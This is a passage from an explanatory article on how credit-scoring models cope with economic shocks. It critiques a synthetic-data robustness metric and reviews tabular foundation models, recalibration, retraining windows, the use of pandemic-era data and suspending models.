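| 0.800, then 0.700 | 0.800, then 0.800 | 0.50 |
| 0.700, then 0.750 | 0.701, then 0.752 | 0.76 |

In the top row, the artificial data halve the damage. Most lenders would welcome that, but the uplift is almost zero because B still lost some AUC. In the bottom row, the shock did no damage and the two versions are practically the same, yet the uplift is the highest of the three.

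The formula is also extremely sensitive to small differences in AUC. The factor in front of the brackets is 0.007 if B trails A by 0.005 after the shock, and 0.993 if B leads by 0.005. Chance can easily move an AUC by that much, so a high score and a score of zero may reflect the same underlying performance. This seems to happen in the datasets without a shock. Varshavskiy and colleagues split the Uzbek and Jordanian loans at random, so there was nothing to stabilise, but the uplift still reached 0.74 for Uzbekistan and 0.57 for Jordan.

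As noted earlier, ten of Azerbaijan's 64 scores are impossible because they exceed the formula's limit of about 0.95, the highest at 0.998. A different slope doesn't explain them, because the paper's appendix gives a single set of slopes for all datasets. The researchers also tried a slope of 200 in place of 100, but that would raise the limit only to 0.972. Taking medians over the 51 splits doesn't explain the scores either, because the limit applies to every split. The public code from zypl ai, which developed zGAN and employs the researchers, covers only the open Lending Club data, so outsiders can't recalculate the Azerbaijani scores.

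### Did the outliers help?

Varshavskiy and colleagues support their method with two percentages, the more impressive of which is 83%. This is the proportion of the three best results for each of the four datasets that came from training with outliers (10 out of 12). But seven of the eight shares they tried included outliers, so even if outliers made no difference, they would account for 87.5% of the best results on average (10.5 out of 12).

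The paper also reports that adding outliers improved stability in 135 of 256 cases (53%), but those 256 include 32 cases without any outliers. It doesn't explain how it counted the 135, and its tables contain only 118 scores above zero. These are 17 of the 32 scores without outliers (53%) and 101 of the 224 with them (45%).

A fairer test is to compare each score with that of the same model and dataset at 0% outliers:

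| Loans from | Higher with outliers | Lower with outliers | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 12 | 25 | 19 |
| Uzbekistan | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Azerbaijan | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Lending Club | 11 | 6 | 39 |
| Total | 59 | 69 | 96 |

Adding outliers lowered the uplift slightly more often than it raised it. When it made no difference, both scores were zero. The paper suggests that outliers help most when DS is large, but in Tajikistan, which has the largest DS, they lowered the score twice as often as they raised it. Outliers raised the score more often than they lowered it only in Azerbaijan and Lending Club, and Azerbaijan is the dataset with the impossible scores.

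A lender would also have to choose the share of outliers before the shock. Varshavskiy and colleagues recommend 5 to 10%. The best outlier result came at 5% for Azerbaijan, but at 50% for Uzbekistan and 100% for Tajikistan and Lending Club. For one neural network on the Lending Club data, the uplift was 0.79 with 10% outliers, zero with 50% and 0.89 with 100%. No obvious mechanism would produce this pattern, and noise amplified by the steep formula seems more likely.

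Artificial data without outliers did no worse, and it produced the single highest score for Tajikistan. Given how the metric behaves, that isn't strong evidence for artificial data either. The idea may still have merit, but judging it would require the AUC and calibration of both versions before and after each shock, with margins of error.

### Do tabular foundation models withstand shifts better?

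A tabular foundation model is trained on a huge number of tables, most or all of them artificial, before a lender uses it. The lender supplies past loans and their outcomes as context, and the model predicts the outcomes of new applications without further training. TabPFN, which achieved many of the highest uplifts above, is one of these models. Training on so many tables might make a model less dependent on the conditions in one lender's records.

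Helli and colleagues trained a drift-resilient version of TabPFN on artificial tables that change gradually. Most of its large overall gain came from artificial test data. On the eight artificial datasets, the AUC rose from 0.749 for the best competitor to 0.844. On the ten real ones, it rose only from 0.820 to 0.822, well within the margin of error. Calibration on the real data improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies falling from 0.083 to 0.062. That would be useful to a lender even if the model ranked borrowers no better.

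In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on three tasks from Gardner and colleagues' benchmark. Average losses in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better on familiar data generally also did better on unfamiliar data, as with older methods, and none was especially robust. The paper's comparison of models trained on real tables with models trained on artificial ones is unreliable, because it puts Google's TabFM in the first group while describing TabFM's training data as artificial.

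One of the three tasks involves home-equity credit lines, and accuracy on it fell by 22.6 percentage points in Gardner and colleagues' tests. The foundation models lost at most 0.06 in AUC on the same split. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast suggests that models still ranked borrowers nearly as well as before, and that the yes-or-no decisions failed because the repayment rate was very different in the new group. A lender could repair much of that damage by correcting the probabilities.

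A larger benchmark, *Beyond IID* (2026), compares 11 models on 142 datasets, some of them split by time. Foundation models were competitive with tuned tree ensembles and neural networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows. After accounting for table size, the researchers found that foundation models had no significant disadvantage on data split by time, but did have one on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes TabPFN, although they do report its weaknesses. The benchmark mainly ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show how much any model's performance fell over time.

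*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest foundation models ranked borrowers best on average, with the largest advantage when data were scarce or defaults rare. When the researchers reduced the default rate to 0.25%, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.718, against 0.683 for a leading tree ensemble and 0.689 for logistic regression. However, TabPFN-3 systematically underestimated the average default risk, which could lead a lender to set aside too little in reserves.

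None of these studies split its data at a shock. Helli and colleagues chose the dividing dates at random. Loza and colleagues separated people by region, household poverty or credit risk. *Beyond IID* chose dates to suit how far ahead each application needs to predict. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of a dataset for testing, but they call for tests on later periods. Foundation models may cope well with shocks, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

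### Finding fragile models in advance

A more modest way to prepare is to find out which models depend on something fragile. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* examines eight tasks from a company's supply chain, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Each model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Between the first half of 2020 and the months after July, the actual rate fell by 0.1 percentage points for predicting the sales office and by 77.1 points for predicting payment terms.

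Standard measures of shift, including PSI, detected a change in all eight tasks but barely correlated with the damage. The damage correlated much more strongly (0.83) with how heavily a model relied on its most important feature before the test period. Two of the three worst models relied most on the sales document number, and almost none of the document numbers in the test data had appeared in the training data. The model for the sales office also relied heavily on one feature, but that feature's values stayed largely the same.

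A lender can run this check at any time and could then drop or limit a feature that dominates the model and is likely to change in a crisis. The proposed warning level, 40% of total influence, comes from the same eight tasks, so it needs more testing. The link was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for boosted trees. Because both periods fall within the pandemic, the results apply more to its later course than to its start.

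A model's own confidence can also be misleading during a shock. In the paper's three worst tasks, the models became more certain of their answers as they became less accurate. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to staff would have missed many of these errors.

### Recalibrate or retrain?

Once outcomes start to arrive, a lender can recalibrate the model by fitting a simple correction to its predictions. The simplest correction adds one number to everyone's log-odds, and it needs relatively few outcomes because the lender estimates only that number. With 500 new loans and 50 defaults, the 95% margin of error for the correction is roughly 0.3, so the estimated odds could be about a third too high or a quarter too low. This is crude, but much better than leaving the model uncorrected when the odds of default have doubled.

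Such a correction does not change how the model ranks borrowers. To repair the ranking, the lender has to change how the model uses its features, which requires far more data. With 20 features and dozens of industries, fifty defaults provide very little information about any one industry. A compromise is to estimate a separate correction for each of a few large groups, such as borrowers in closed industries and everyone else.

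Evidence on retraining during a shock is mixed. Retraining coincided with worse results at the German hospital and better ones in Toronto. In the supply-chain study, retraining every quarter raised the success rate by 18.9 percentage points on one of the three badly damaged tasks and by 15.5 points on another, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% on the third. The 18.9-point gain comes from a single training run and has a p-value of 0.036. After correction for testing three tasks, the p-value is 0.11, which is not significant. Most of that gain appeared only in the last two months of the test period, so retraining helped little just after the models failed.

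The same study tried a method that keeps widening the sets of possible answers until they contain the right one often enough. This raised the share of sets containing the right answer by 48 to 72 percentage points on the damaged tasks. But for one task with 459 possible answers, the typical set grew to include between 74% and 89% of them, too many to help anyone choose.

### How much old data to keep

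A lender that retrains its model after a shock has to decide whether to include loans from before it. Using only new loans avoids outdated information but leaves a small sample. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, analyse this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Old data bias the estimate towards the old state but reduce its variance by making it less dependent on chance. Including some data that the lender knows are out of date can therefore make forecasts more accurate.

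Suppose a lender wants to estimate the new default rate for one kind of applicant. It has outcomes for 200 loans from after the shock and up to 5,000 from before it, when the rate was 5%. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) when the lender estimates the rate as a simple average of the outcomes of all the loans it keeps.

| Old loans kept | Error if the new rate is 7% | Error if the new rate is 11% |
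|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 150 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 5.8 points |

Keeping 150 old loans gives a better estimate than keeping none after the small shock, but a worse one after the large shock. Keeping all 5,000 after the large shock makes the estimate far worse. Old data also becomes less useful as new data accumulates. With 2,000 new loans instead of 200, the error after the small shock would be about 0.6 points with or without the 150 old ones.

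But the lender doesn't know the new rate, which is what it wants to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann consider choosing the window that gives the most accurate forecasts for recent cases, or averaging the forecasts from several windows. Averaging seems safer in the first months, because there are too few recent cases to identify the best window.

Helli and colleagues' results fit this trade-off. They trained most of the competing models both on all past data and on the latest period only. On the real datasets, where the shifts were milder, using only the latest period lowered the AUC of CatBoost, a popular tree ensemble, from 0.79 to 0.75. On the artificial datasets, where the shifts were stronger, it raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.68. CatBoost did better still on the artificial data, at 0.73, when it was trained on every period with the period as an extra feature. A lender could do the same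 by adding a column that marks loans made after the shock. The model can then learn a separate relationship where the new data support one and otherwise rely on the old loans.

Foundation models would make such experiments quicker, because changing the data only requires supplying a different context. They also perform well on small tables, which a lender needs when it has only a few hundred outcomes from after a shock. Baesens and colleagues list how to choose between recent and older loans for the context as an open research question. TabPFN-3 tends to underestimate default risk, so a lender would also have to recalibrate its predictions.

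### Do shock-period data belong in later training?

When conditions return to normal, the shock remains in the historical data. Economists faced this problem soon after the spring of 2020, when employment and output moved by many times their usual amounts. Standard forecasting models estimate how each economic series depends on its own past values and those of the other series, and a few months this extreme can dominate the estimates.

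In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) left out the crisis months when they estimated their model. The model's forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later ones were about as good as those of professional forecasters. They concluded that dropping a few extreme months is a promising alternative to more complicated methods.

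Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, instead keep those months and model them as unusually volatile. A month in which the typical surprise is ten times its normal size then gets about one hundredth of the normal weight. They agree that dropping the months may be acceptable for estimating how the series are related, but they think it is a mistake for forecasting, because a model estimated without them greatly underestimates how uncertain the future is.

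Both approaches transfer only partly to loans. An economic model has one row per month, so four extreme months produce only four unusual rows. A lender may have thousands of loans from the same four months, and each looks ordinary because a default in 2020 is recorded the same way as one in 2019. But a model trained on these loans can learn a misleading link between features and outcome. In the earlier example, the average default rate was 1.9% in a normal year and 1.8% in a shutdown with government support. A model trained on both would learn that mass unemployment does not raise defaults. In a later shutdown without support, it would predict a default rate of about 2% when the true rate was 6.8%.

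Dropping the pandemic loans would avoid that error, but the lender would also lose what may be its only data from a severe shock. If the model is meant to rank applicants in ordinary times, the lender can drop or down-weight these loans without losing much accuracy, provided it has plenty of others. A lender that wants to estimate losses in a crisis should keep them and record what was unusual, for example by adding columns for government payments and forbearance. Data from one pandemic are too limited to estimate the effects of such columns precisely, so the lender should also test how its forecast changes without the payments and forbearance.

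In 2022, the European Banking Authority issued principles for judging whether data affected by COVID-19 are representative enough for the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. This is hard to judge because it depends on the conditions the model will face. Loans from 2020 may represent the next pandemic well, but they may represent the next banking crisis badly and an ordinary year not at all.

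### Learning from earlier shocks

A lender that needs a correction before any outcomes have arrived can estimate one from past shocks. Wang and Eck's postshock package supports this method. The analyst collects similar earlier events, estimates how far each moved its series away from the expected path, and combines these effects into an adjustment for the present forecast. The analyst can give more weight to the events that most resemble the current one.

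Suppose three past recessions raised the log-odds of default by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Their average is 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds, so a predicted default rate of 5% becomes 9.6%. The smallest and largest shifts would give 7.3% and 12.5%, a range that shows how little three events can establish. The method adjusts only the overall level of predicted risk, unless the lender has separate records for different industries or kinds of borrower.

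Its main weakness is the choice of past shocks for comparison. In spring 2020, a US car lender would naturally have looked to the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, in which defaults rose with unemployment. The adjustment would have raised its forecast, but defaults then fell. The lender could not have learned from the earlier recessions how generous the government would be. The lender would have been wiser to prepare one forecast with government support and one without, and to move between them as the policy became clear. Banks' manual adjustments in 2020 involved the same kind of judgement, but a written list of past shocks and their weights at least lets others check it.

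### Switching the model off

The last option is to suspend the model. Many US small-business lenders in effect did this in March 2020 when they stopped lending. Suppose a lender earns 300 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on a default. At a default rate of 5%, it earns 85,000 euros on 1,000 loans. If the odds of default double, the rate rises to 9.5% and it loses 108,500 euros on the same loans. If the lender must either continue as before or stop, it should stop once it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that the odds have doubled.

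But the lender usually has other choices. A loan breaks even at a default risk of about 7%, so if the shock has left the ranking intact, the lender can recalibrate the model and keep lending to everyone below that level. Suspension makes most sense when the ranking is in doubt, because then the lender can't tell which applicants are still safe. The lender could also suspend the model only for the industries most affected, or have staff review those applications, as some car lenders did. Staff are slower and limited in number, and they can also misjudge a situation nobody has experienced.

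Suspension also means that a lender that makes no loans in April will have no April loans to learn from a year later, and it won't find out whether its old model would have worked. Deliberately making a limited number of loans would solve this, but the number can't be tiny. With 100 loans, the lender would expect 5 defaults if nothing had changed and 9 or 10 if the odds of default had doubled, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. With 500 loans, it would expect 25 or about 48, which it could tell apart quite reliably. If the odds had doubled, those 500 loans would lose about 54,000 euros, half the cost of carrying on as before.

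Applicants are harmed too. A business that would have repaid may close because nobody would lend to it for three months, and this error never appears in the lender's records. By contrast, when the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors kept examining patients and could still recognise the illness themselves. A lender without staff who can assess applications has no such fallback unless it arranges one before the shock.
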